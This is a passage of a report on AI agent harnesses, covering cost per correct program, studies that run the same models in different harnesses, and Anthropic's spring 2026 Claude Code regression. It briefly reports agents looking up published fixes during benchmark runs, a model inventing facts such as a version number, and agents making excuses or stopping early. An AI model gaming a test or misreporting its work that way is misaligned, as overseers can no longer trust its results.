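| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | c | 3.3c |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | $0.273 | $0.273 |

Checked Luna is cheaper than Sol with or without checks. Whether it is cheaper than unchecked Luna depends on c, the cost of an unchecked Luna attempt. The two cost the same when c is about 8 cents (0.273 × 0.3), so the checks save money only if they multiply the cost of a Luna attempt by less than 3.3. They multiplied the cost of a Sol attempt by 6.6. If the same were true for Luna, an unchecked attempt would cost about 4 cents and an accepted service about 14 cents, which is half the cost of an accepted service with checks. Letting Luna try again without checks until a service passed might then have been the cheapest option.

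That option requires the acceptance tests to run after every attempt. Without them, a firm cannot tell the three good services from the seven bad ones. The formula leaves out the cost of a bad service once it is in use, as well as the cost of writing the contract and the tests. If writing them adds $500 to what a firm would spend anyway, the firm would have to build about 3,800 services to recover the money, because checked Luna saves 13 cents per service compared with unchecked Sol. A firm that already maintains such a contract for its own developers would recover its costs much sooner.

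Cost per correct program can also be used to judge other ways of improving reliability, such as letting the model reason for longer. In Luu's Zstd test, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a fully correct program about 63% of the time at medium effort, for $3.50 a run, and 77% of the time at extra-high effort, for $5.50. The cost per correct program therefore rises from about $5.56 to $7.14. The extra effort is worth paying for if wrong programs are hard to detect or expensive, but not if the firm can cheaply reject them and try again.

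Cost figures for agents can be unreliable. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, also compared harnesses by cost per solved task, and had to correct an earlier version because the software had recorded usage incorrectly. In the corrected version, 58 runs still had no usage record, and depending on which harness those runs belonged to, one harness cost anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much per solved task as the other. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports threefold differences in cost per task between harnesses running the same model.

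### How far the result reaches

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for such estimates, is about 11% to 60% for three passes in ten runs and 72% to 100% for ten passes in ten. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for Luna's improvement. If the checks had made no difference, all seven failures would have fallen in the same group of ten runs only about once in 320 experiments.

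The Sol result does not rule out a small benefit from the checks, because an agent that fails 5% of the time would still pass ten times in a row in about 60% of such experiments (0.95¹⁰). For a service that handles payments, removing a 5% failure rate could easily justify another $2.27 per build. The experiment does rule out a large benefit for Sol on this task.

These results come from one new service, built from an unusually detailed brief by models set to low reasoning effort. With a vaguer brief, Sol might have needed the contract as well. Existing software is harder to check, and Böckeler notes that old systems with many accumulated shortcuts need a harness most but are also the hardest to build one for.

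Other tests partly support the idea that weaker models gain more from their harness. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) cites tests by the company Ramp in which GPT-6 Luna solved 52.4% of programming tasks in its own harness and 42.6% in a generic one, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost only 0.4 points with the generic one. But GPT-6.1 Terra, a much stronger model than Luna, lost as much as Luna did. A model's general strength is therefore only a rough guide to how much its harness matters.

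The boundary also moves quickly. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Luu repeated the Zstd test with a newer model, which produced a fully correct program more than 99% of the time at medium effort, for about $1. Adding instructions about testing could barely improve on that. When the task was to write a version of the document converter Pandoc, which is much larger, none of the same instructions led to a fully correct program, even after an average of about 14 rounds of work.

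Jain's design applies least well to agents that decide individual cases. Jain's agents finished their work before anyone used the service, so a firm could test each attempt and discard the bad ones with little loss. An agent that approves refunds makes a new decision for every customer, with no known correct answer to check it against. The firm can measure the agent's pass rate on old cases, but for new ones it has to rely on that rate and on whatever rules the harness can enforce before a refund is paid.

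Foma suggests running a model several times on the real task before building any checks for it. Jain now recommends that firms whose model passes every time drop the continuous checks and keep the acceptance tests as a final gate, although he has not yet measured this setup. Ten runs are too few for this decision if failures are expensive. A model would have to pass 73 times without a failure to put the lower end of the 95% interval for its pass rate at 95%, and those runs would cost about $30 at Sol's price without checks.

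## The same models run in different harnesses

Jain kept his agents in one harness, Codex, and varied the checks around them. A firm also has to choose a harness, usually together with a model. Leaderboards don't help much with this choice, because most publish one score per model, from whichever harness the submitter used. Several studies from 2026 therefore ran the same models in different harnesses. One concludes that the harness often matters more than the model, while another concludes that changing the harness usually makes no more difference than rerunning the same agent.

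### The binding constraint thesis

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when leading models of similar strength are compared on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. The paper calls this the binding constraint thesis. It does not cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others.

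Their reasoning comes from control theory, which studies how a controller keeps a system on course by measuring its errors and feeding them back. A model acts only on the context that the harness builds, so it can correct a mistake only if the harness returns some sign of it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot shorten the delay between the harness detecting a fault and reporting it to the model. In the expense claim this delay was a single step, because the harness blocked the €430 and immediately returned the reason. The researchers propose measuring such delays and how quickly relevant information drops out of the context, but they measured neither in their own experiment.

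Public leaderboards show that the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on shared tests, shows larger differences on another set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a generalist harness, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two harnesses. Guo and colleagues report a similar case from a leaderboard of command-line tasks, where GPT-5 scores between 33.9% and 49.6% depending on the harness.

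Different teams built these harnesses with different amounts of effort, and SWE-agent was designed for programming, so the leaderboards cannot show which parts of a harness make the difference, as Yunbei Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For their own experiment, they built three harnesses and ran three models twice in each, on 100 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the entire history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarized old steps, offered fewer tools and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier checkpoint.

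| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Two runs of the same model and harness never differed by more than one task, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

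However, much of this result comes from the study's design. The researchers picked models that scored within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses to be as different as possible. A firm is unlikely to consider a harness that never retries a failed call. The agents also had only 50 steps, and in the logs, those in the minimal harness often ran out after finding a plausible fix. Annotators had rated 91 of the 100 tasks as less than an hour's work for a person, so the study is a weak test of a claim about long tasks.

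### Model, harness and interaction

A harness can be better for every model, as the full one was here, or it can suit some models and hinder others. Suppose two models decide expense claims in two harnesses, with these invented shares of correct decisions:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 58% | 74% | 66% |
| Average | 69% | 67% | 68% |

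The two harnesses have nearly equal average scores, but model A scores higher in X and model B scores higher in Y. A firm that chose X for its better average and then used model B would lose 16 points.

The total spread of the four scores can be expressed as their variance, the average squared distance from the overall mean of 68. It is (12² + 8² + 10² + 6²) ÷ 4 = 86, and it splits into three parts:

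total variance = model + harness + interaction

The two model averages each lie 2 points from the overall mean of 68, so the model contributes 2² = 4 to the variance. The harness averages each lie 1 point away, so the harness contributes 1. The interaction is the difference between a score and what these averages predict. For model A in harness X, they predict 70 + 69 − 68 = 71, and the actual score of 80 is 9 points higher. All four scores differ from their predictions by 9 points, so the interaction contributes 9² = 81. That is 94% of the total variance, so the averages are almost no help in choosing which pair to buy.

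The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in the OpenHands harness and 30% in the PI harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Each model-harness pair had only one scored run, but Claude's drop of 17 tasks is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

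In the experiment by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, one harness was best for all three models. Splitting the variance of their nine scores gives 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the harness and 1.8 for the interaction between them. Their headline figure, that harness variance was 7.8 times model variance, includes the interaction in both variances. They also cite six changes in the ranking of models as evidence of interaction, but some of these depend on differences of half a percentage point.

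Real scores also vary by chance, so the same pair scores differently when it runs again. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, therefore adds a fourth part to the split for variation between repeated runs. A study that runs each pair only once cannot separate this variation from a true interaction.

### Reruns as a control

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used reruns to measure that chance variation directly. They ran seven models in each of three production harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest, gives the model only a command line and never compacts the history. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators had rated at an hour or more, and four also attempted 447 of the remaining tasks. The researchers reran every model in at least one harness and five in all three.

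Any two runs were compared by counting the tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. When only one harness solved a task in the first run, it was not reliably the only one to solve that task in the second. Agents edited nearly the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

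The changes in outcomes after a harness swap mostly cancelled out. The number of changes alone could not show that two harnesses were equally good, because the changes could all have favoured one of them. On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses had the highest pass rate on two models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. On the larger set, in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points either way. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

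The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show why the reruns were needed. In the first run of the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A researcher with only the second run would have reported that OpenCode was better.

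Small test sets make such errors likely. A set of 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while a set of 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. The 2-point gain that one vendor advertises for its harness is too small for either set to detect reliably.

In Liu and Han's early runs, agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access and looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of the scored attempts in which they looked up the fix, and 71% of those in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and cut off web access. If a comparison allows web access, a harness can score higher by making the answer easier to find.

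To check whether the result was specific to repairing software, they ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, twice in each harness. The intervals exclude a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other.

### Cut-off answers, hung commands and malformed edits

Liu and Han did find harness effects, which depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the tasks, against 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode probably scored lower because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed, and in 32 of the 34 the agent had not changed the code. Claude Code had replies cut off in 52 attempts, but it asked the model to continue, and only one attempt ended because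 of a cut-off reply. Mini-SWE-agent never reached the limit.

Two follow-up tests support this explanation but don't settle it. Quadrupling the limit raised OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. Giving OpenCode the request to continue that Claude Code uses raised the average pass rate from 58.5% to 63.4%. Neither gain was statistically significant. Dropping every task on which either harness hit a limit roughly halves the gap between the harnesses, so something else may also contribute.

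With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. A firm that had rejected OpenCode after testing it with Qwen would have rejected the best of the three harnesses for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Li and colleagues found similar mechanisms by reading the records of failed attempts. PI ends a run when a reply is cut off, while another harness, openJiuwen, keeps the model's partial reasoning and asks it to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs, and 48 of them later earned some credit. PI also sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits and did well in PI. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept submitting an edit without its content.

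A firm comparing lists of features could easily overlook these small design choices. They matter when a model makes a mistake that the harness handles badly, so a harness's record with one model may not carry over to the next.

### Costs

The harness had a more visible effect on cost in Liu and Han's study, although this too depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in the first run and 4 times as much in the second. That model solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts in Claude Code, at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and 36 in OpenCode, at 1.36 yuan. The difference in the number of tasks solved is within the range of chance.

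The number of tokens an attempt uses depends on the fixed text the harness sends with every step, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions come to about 16,600 tokens per step, OpenCode's to 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's to 800. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens overall with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the harness resends a growing history at each step.

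Higher spending did not reliably improve results in other studies either. In the command-line tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks in PI at $4.66 each and 52% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94 each.

### Failing the task and failing to finish

A pass rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that finishes normally but gets the task wrong and one that crashes, runs out of time or produces nothing usable. In *When Agents Fail*, Shao Zhang and colleagues measured these two kinds of failure separately across 52,168 attempts on six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task.

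Their valid completion rate is the share of attempts that end normally and hand over a result that the grading software can evaluate, whether or not the result is correct. In symbols, each attempt scores

U = N × V

where N is 1 if the attempt ended normally and V is 1 if it left a usable result, and both are otherwise 0. The valid completion rate is the average of U over all attempts. An expense agent that pays the wrong amount and closes the claim properly has completed validly. An agent that works out the right amount but crashes before it records a decision has not.

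The table gives the results for the main pairs on programming tasks. Like Liu and Han, the researchers used the 45 tasks rated at an hour or more. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved, followed by the valid completion rate.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31% / 99% | 32% / 99% | 36% / 94% | 36% / 99% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31% / 48% | 63% / 95% | 52% / 87% | 31% / 71% |
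| Kimi K2.7 | 16% / 26% | 49% / 95% | 42% / 96% | 11% / 39% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15% / 81% | 22% / 89% | 25% / 92% | 27% / 98% |

DeepSeek almost always finished but solved only about a third of the tasks, so a harness that crashes less would not help it much. By contrast, more than half of Kimi's attempts in Codex ended abnormally or left no usable result. In OpenCode, Kimi finished 95% of its attempts and solved over four times as many tasks.

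The gaps between harnesses are much smaller among model-harness pairs that reliably finish their tasks. Kimi's scores span 38 points across all four harnesses. Among pairs with a valid completion rate of at least 87%, the widest gap for any model is about 11 points, and the gaps for DeepSeek and Qwen are 5 points or less. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of finishing, since an agent that is already failing at a hard task is also more likely to run out of time.

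The best harness also depended on the task. MiniMax solved about half as many programming tasks in Codex as in OpenCode. But on a benchmark that requires an agent to track a long history and bring an application to an exact final state, it solved 87% of tasks in Codex and 21% in OpenCode. Across all six benchmarks combined, MiniMax and Kimi each did best in OpenCode, while Qwen did best in Codex.

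An agent can have a high rate of valid completion and still do poor work. On a benchmark of simulated office work that lasts several days, Kimi finished every attempt in Codex but scored only 12 points out of 100. In OpenCode it finished 88% of attempts and scored 70. A firm that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have found no problems with Kimi in Codex. The researchers examined whether the scores differed because Kimi sometimes announced an action in its reasoning and then made no tool call. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi and 6.75% in Codex, but those attempts scored almost as well as the others, so most of the gap in scores between harnesses remains unexplained.

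The opposite happened in 25 programming attempts, where the agent solved the problem and the run then ended abnormally. If a run by an agent that pays expense claims ended this way, an automatic retry could pay the same claim twice. The harness would have to check the payment ledger before retrying.

### Why the studies disagree

To make the studies easier to compare, the table applies the variance split to their published scores. For Liu and Han, it uses the hard tasks and only the four models with similar results, because the thesis concerns comparable models. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 300 work tasks. For that study, the table covers the 274 tasks without images or other media and omits the two small models that the researchers ran on their own machines.

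| Study | What it compared | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunbei Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, 3 purpose-built harnesses | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| Liu and Han | 4 models, 3 production harnesses | 57% | 2% | 42% |
| Shao Zhang and colleagues, programming tasks | 4 models, 4 production harnesses | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Harness-Bench | 8 models, 7 production harnesses | 31% | 28% | 41% |

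*Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

The harness matters more than the model only where researchers built the harnesses to differ. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues proposed testing their thesis by comparing the average spread across harnesses with the average spread across models. By that test, the two are about equal in the last two rows. Liu and Han's data show a larger effect for the model, although 45 tasks leave a wide margin of error. The weaker form of the thesis, that the harness can matter about as much as the model, holds in two of the three independent data sets, but the stronger form does not.

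Even where the harness matters about as much as the model, the result depends on a few cases. In *Harness-Bench*, about three-quarters of the harness share comes from one weak harness, Nanobot. In the programming results of *When Agents Fail*, the share comes largely from DeepAgents and Codex, in which two of the models often failed to finish. A firm that ruled out the model-harness pairs that plainly do not work would gain much less from choosing among the rest.

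A harness's score can depend more on its adapter, the software that connects it to a benchmark, than on its design. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Conditions also differed among the three harnesses in their own study. OpenCode had less time than Claude Code on some tasks, and Claude Code reached most models through a translation layer. When they tested the effects of these differences, extra time raised OpenCode's result by one success in about 90 attempts, and Claude Code did not take the lead on the hard tasks when it ran Anthropic's own model without the layer.

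*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of five models in three harnesses, with three attempts per question. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher in the two harnesses with a separate planning stage than in a plain loop. But the plain loop operated a web browser, while the other two used a search service, so the difference in tools may explain more of the gap than the planning does. A software fault also spoiled many runs, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, varied by only 6 points between harnesses.

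Single runs exaggerate the range between the best and worst harness. In *Harness-Bench*, the range was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, with one run per model-harness pair. Liu and Han cite reruns of a single setup whose scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If *Harness-Bench* scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between reruns, seven equally good harnesses would still span about 4 points on average. Chance could account for a large part of the smaller ranges but little of Qwen's. The same caution applies to *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks on which ten models had a median range of 8.6 points across five harnesses.

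The answer also depends on which models are compared. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), twelve models in one harness ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. Five harnesses running GPT-5.5 spanned 4.9 points, and three running Claude Opus 4.7 spanned 7.2. The wider spread among models is less evidence of the model's importance than it appears, because the twelve included some much weaker than the best and a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. Adherents of the binding constraint thesis would expect the same result. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) separates the two effects statistically across many benchmarks and finds significant differences for more models than harnesses. Its method assumes that a harness adds or subtracts the same amount for every model, so it cannot detect the reversals that *Finding the Right Fit* reported.

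After these corrections, the studies still disagree about whether stronger models depend less on their harness. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. Starace predicted the same pattern but instead found that the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness on the harder questions. The type of task may explain part of the conflict. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The more complex harness helped weak models most when the task was to repair a known fault, but strong models could benefit more on open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, because they could use its additional features. This study and Starace's both ran all models with reasoning switched off, so the pattern may differ for models as firms normally use them.

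Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with a checkable result, and most of it from programming. The closest case to a business decision is a policy-review task in *Harness-Bench* that includes a claim with a missing receipt. Of 70 model-harness pairs, 64 made the right main rulings, but 21 left an applicable exception out of the policy clauses they had to cite. Four models included the exception in every harness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in only three of the seven. That difference would matter to an auditor who needs to know why the firm paid a claim, but a score for correct rulings alone would not show it. Scores for completed work also don't measure how a harness affects safety or compliance with rules, which require separate tests.

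*Harness-Bench* also estimates the benefit of choosing a harness for each model. The researchers picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one good harness for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged. A gain of that size may not repay the cost of switching for a firm that already has a working pair. The larger risk is changing the model inside an existing harness without testing the new pair, since the harness may handle the new model's mistakes badly. Running a few dozen old cases twice can reveal a pair that often fails to finish, but detecting a 5-point difference takes several hundred cases.

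## Claude Code's loss of quality in spring 2026

A firm's results can change even after it has carefully tested a model-harness pair, because vendors keep updating their harnesses. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Developers who called the models directly through the API did not have these problems, but the changes also reached the Agent SDK, which firms use to build their own agents.

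### Three changes to the loop

| Change | In effect | Effect on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | The model reasoned less before it proposed an action |
| Fault in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The model could no longer see why it had taken earlier actions |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | The model wrote less between tool calls |

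Claude Code sends an effort setting with its requests. At a higher setting the model reasons for longer, which generally improves the result but takes more time and tokens. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's tests, medium had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A notice in the product explained the change, and most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default and said that lowering it had been the wrong trade-off.

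The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. The harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so the reasons for earlier tool calls are available at each step. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, because the API would have to process the whole history again anyway.

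Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message during a tool call, the model also lost its reasoning about the work in progress. An expense agent with this fault would still see that it had paid €410, but not why it had deducted €20, and might look up the same rule again or give the employee a different reason. The fault also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

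Anthropic made the third change when it released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. A new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task required more detail. In one later evaluation, the instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic did not explain why, but it had noted that writing at length helps Opus 4.7 with hard problems. The model also reads the text it wrote between tool calls when it takes its next step, so limiting that text probably removes some of its written reasoning.

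### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the causes

Only the first two changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. The lower default affected users who had not chosen their own setting, and the fault affected those who returned to an idle session, so two people using the same model on the same day could have very different experiences. At first, the reports looked to Anthropic like normal variation in user feedback. A week before the company published its account, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) was still reporting a theory that users had merely grown used to the tool and now noticed its flaws.

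Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug in how Claude Code cleared old reasoning. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested the public version. An internal experiment made it even harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Idle sessions were a rare case in Anthropic's tests, but some customers used them routinely. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones, and had 11 open when he wrote.

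Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the brevity instruction. Anthropic found the 3% loss only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) reports that an independent daily benchmark of Claude Code also still showed normal results in early April. A benchmark that runs each task from start to finish never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it could not have triggered the fault.

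Customers could not rely on the vendor's first explanation either. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially attributed the problems to changes it had made to reduce delays and token use, and acknowledged the engineering mistakes only later. Many users suspected that the company was saving scarce computing power, but Anthropic denies deliberately degrading its models.

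### What 6,852 sessions showed

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, made the most detailed complaint. Her analysis found that Claude had gone from reading widely before it changed code to editing first, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). The full text, posted online as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from benvanik's own logs.

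The clearest measure is the number of files the agent read for each file it edited. The table shows the weekly figures alongside the known changes to Claude Code.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | The model begins to decide how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
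| 2 March | 2.5 | Anthropic lowers the default effort |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The fault in clearing old reasoning begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline came before 4 March, the date of the first change in Anthropic's account. The analysis also estimated the length of each block of the model's reasoning from the length of its attached signature, since the two are closely correlated. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after 12 March, so the lower default had no visible effect. That fits Laurenzo's statement, reported in *The Claude Code Nerf*, that her team had already set the effort to maximum.

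Anthropic's account therefore confirms only part of the analysis, namely that Claude Code got worse, that the default level of reasoning fell and that some agents lost track of their own work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms closely match the three causes. However, the dates match poorly, because the fault began only a week before the logs end and the brevity instruction came two weeks after. A team on maximum effort also would not have been using the default level of reasoning.

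The analysis instead links the decline mainly to the week in March when Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this changed only the display. He suggested that the February drop could come from adaptive thinking, a setting introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason. In a later post, he examined five transcripts from another user, whose requests had all asked for high effort. The model had made up facts, such as a version number, in steps where it had not reasoned at all, and had been right where it reasoned at length. This possible cause is not among the three in Anthropic's account.

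The logs are good evidence that the agent worked differently on these projects, but much weaker evidence of why, because other things changed too. Claude Code adopted Opus 4.6 in February, so the earliest sessions probably ran on an older model. In early March benvanik went from running at most three agents at a time to running ten or more. According to the analysis, a script for catching excuses and premature stops fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but benvanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour.

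### Thirty-five releases with one model

A controlled experiment can separate the effects of the harness from those of the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness from Alibaba. They hosted one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that nobody else could update it. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 3,500 runs.

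The releases solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with no significant trend. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and the highest came from some of the earliest releases. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The instructions and tool descriptions grew by about 8%, and newer releases called the model 18% more often. These two increases compounded because the harness resends the history with every call.

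Chance can explain much of the variation in scores that Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute to the updates. A release's two runs of the same task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1−p), so p(1−p) averages about 0.0615. A release's score over 100 runs then has a variance of 0.0615 ÷ 100, or a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. With that much noise, the scores of 35 equally good releases would span about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed.

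By the same arithmetic, a test of this size would usually miss a 3-point loss, roughly the size of the drop the brevity instruction may have caused. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,100 runs of each version.

Changes in token use are much easier to detect. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Both changes passed every automated check because the checks tested whether the code worked, not how the agent behaved. Changes to context management and to the layer that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results. Anthropic's bug in clearing old reasoning was of this kind.

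The study covers one harness and a model that solved less than a third of the tasks. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, which could penalize releases that take more steps. Later releases may also suit newer Qwen models better than the one tested. The results show that frequent updates do not necessarily improve an agent, but other harnesses may have improved over the same period.

### Testing a harness with scripted replies

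Developers can test much of a harness without running a model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a method built around Crewroom, Joshi's private harness. A scripted provider replaces the model and returns prepared replies. For the expense agent, the script would propose €430 and then €410, and the test would check that the harness blocks the first payment, returns the reason and makes the second payment exactly once. A simulated clock lets minutes of waiting pass in milliseconds.

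Joshi then records everything the harness does in each scenario, including its requests, log entries and exit codes. After a change to the code, a test fails if the harness's behavior differs from the recording. To check that the tests catch mistakes, he plants small errors in a copy of the code, such as changing a limit on retries from four to three. If no test fails, a scenario is missing. The full set of scenarios takes about four minutes to run and reaches all 62 places where the main loop's code can exit or skip ahead.

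A third kind of test puts a relay between the harness and a real model to delay replies, drop connections or imitate an overloaded service. When every request returned an overload error, Crewroom stopped retrying after about 260 seconds while showing the user a message that it would keep trying for another five minutes.

A scripted test could have caught the fault in Claude Code by moving the clock forward more than an hour, sending several messages and checking that the harness cleared the old reasoning only once. But somebody would have had to think of that scenario, and Anthropic's existing tests missed the fault. A scripted test could not have caught the other two changes, because Claude Code sent the lower effort setting and the brevity instruction as Anthropic intended. Only runs with a real model can show whether such changes make its decisions worse.

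Joshi also checked Crewroom against his own list of 30 requirements. It met 11 and failed 14, and he left 5 untested. One counterexample was enough to fail a requirement, he ran most scenarios only once, and nobody else scored the results. The count is therefore a poor measure of quality, but the individual failures are informative. When he stopped the agent during a command, Crewroom immediately reported the command as aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three attempts. A command that had supposedly timed out after three seconds also finished. If such a command made a payment, an employee who trusted the message might pay again.

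Tests also have to match real use. Crewroom can run in two ways, and the default test run covered only one, so tests for the other had been failing without anyone noticing. Anthropic had a similar gap because some of its staff used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features.

### Retesting after an update

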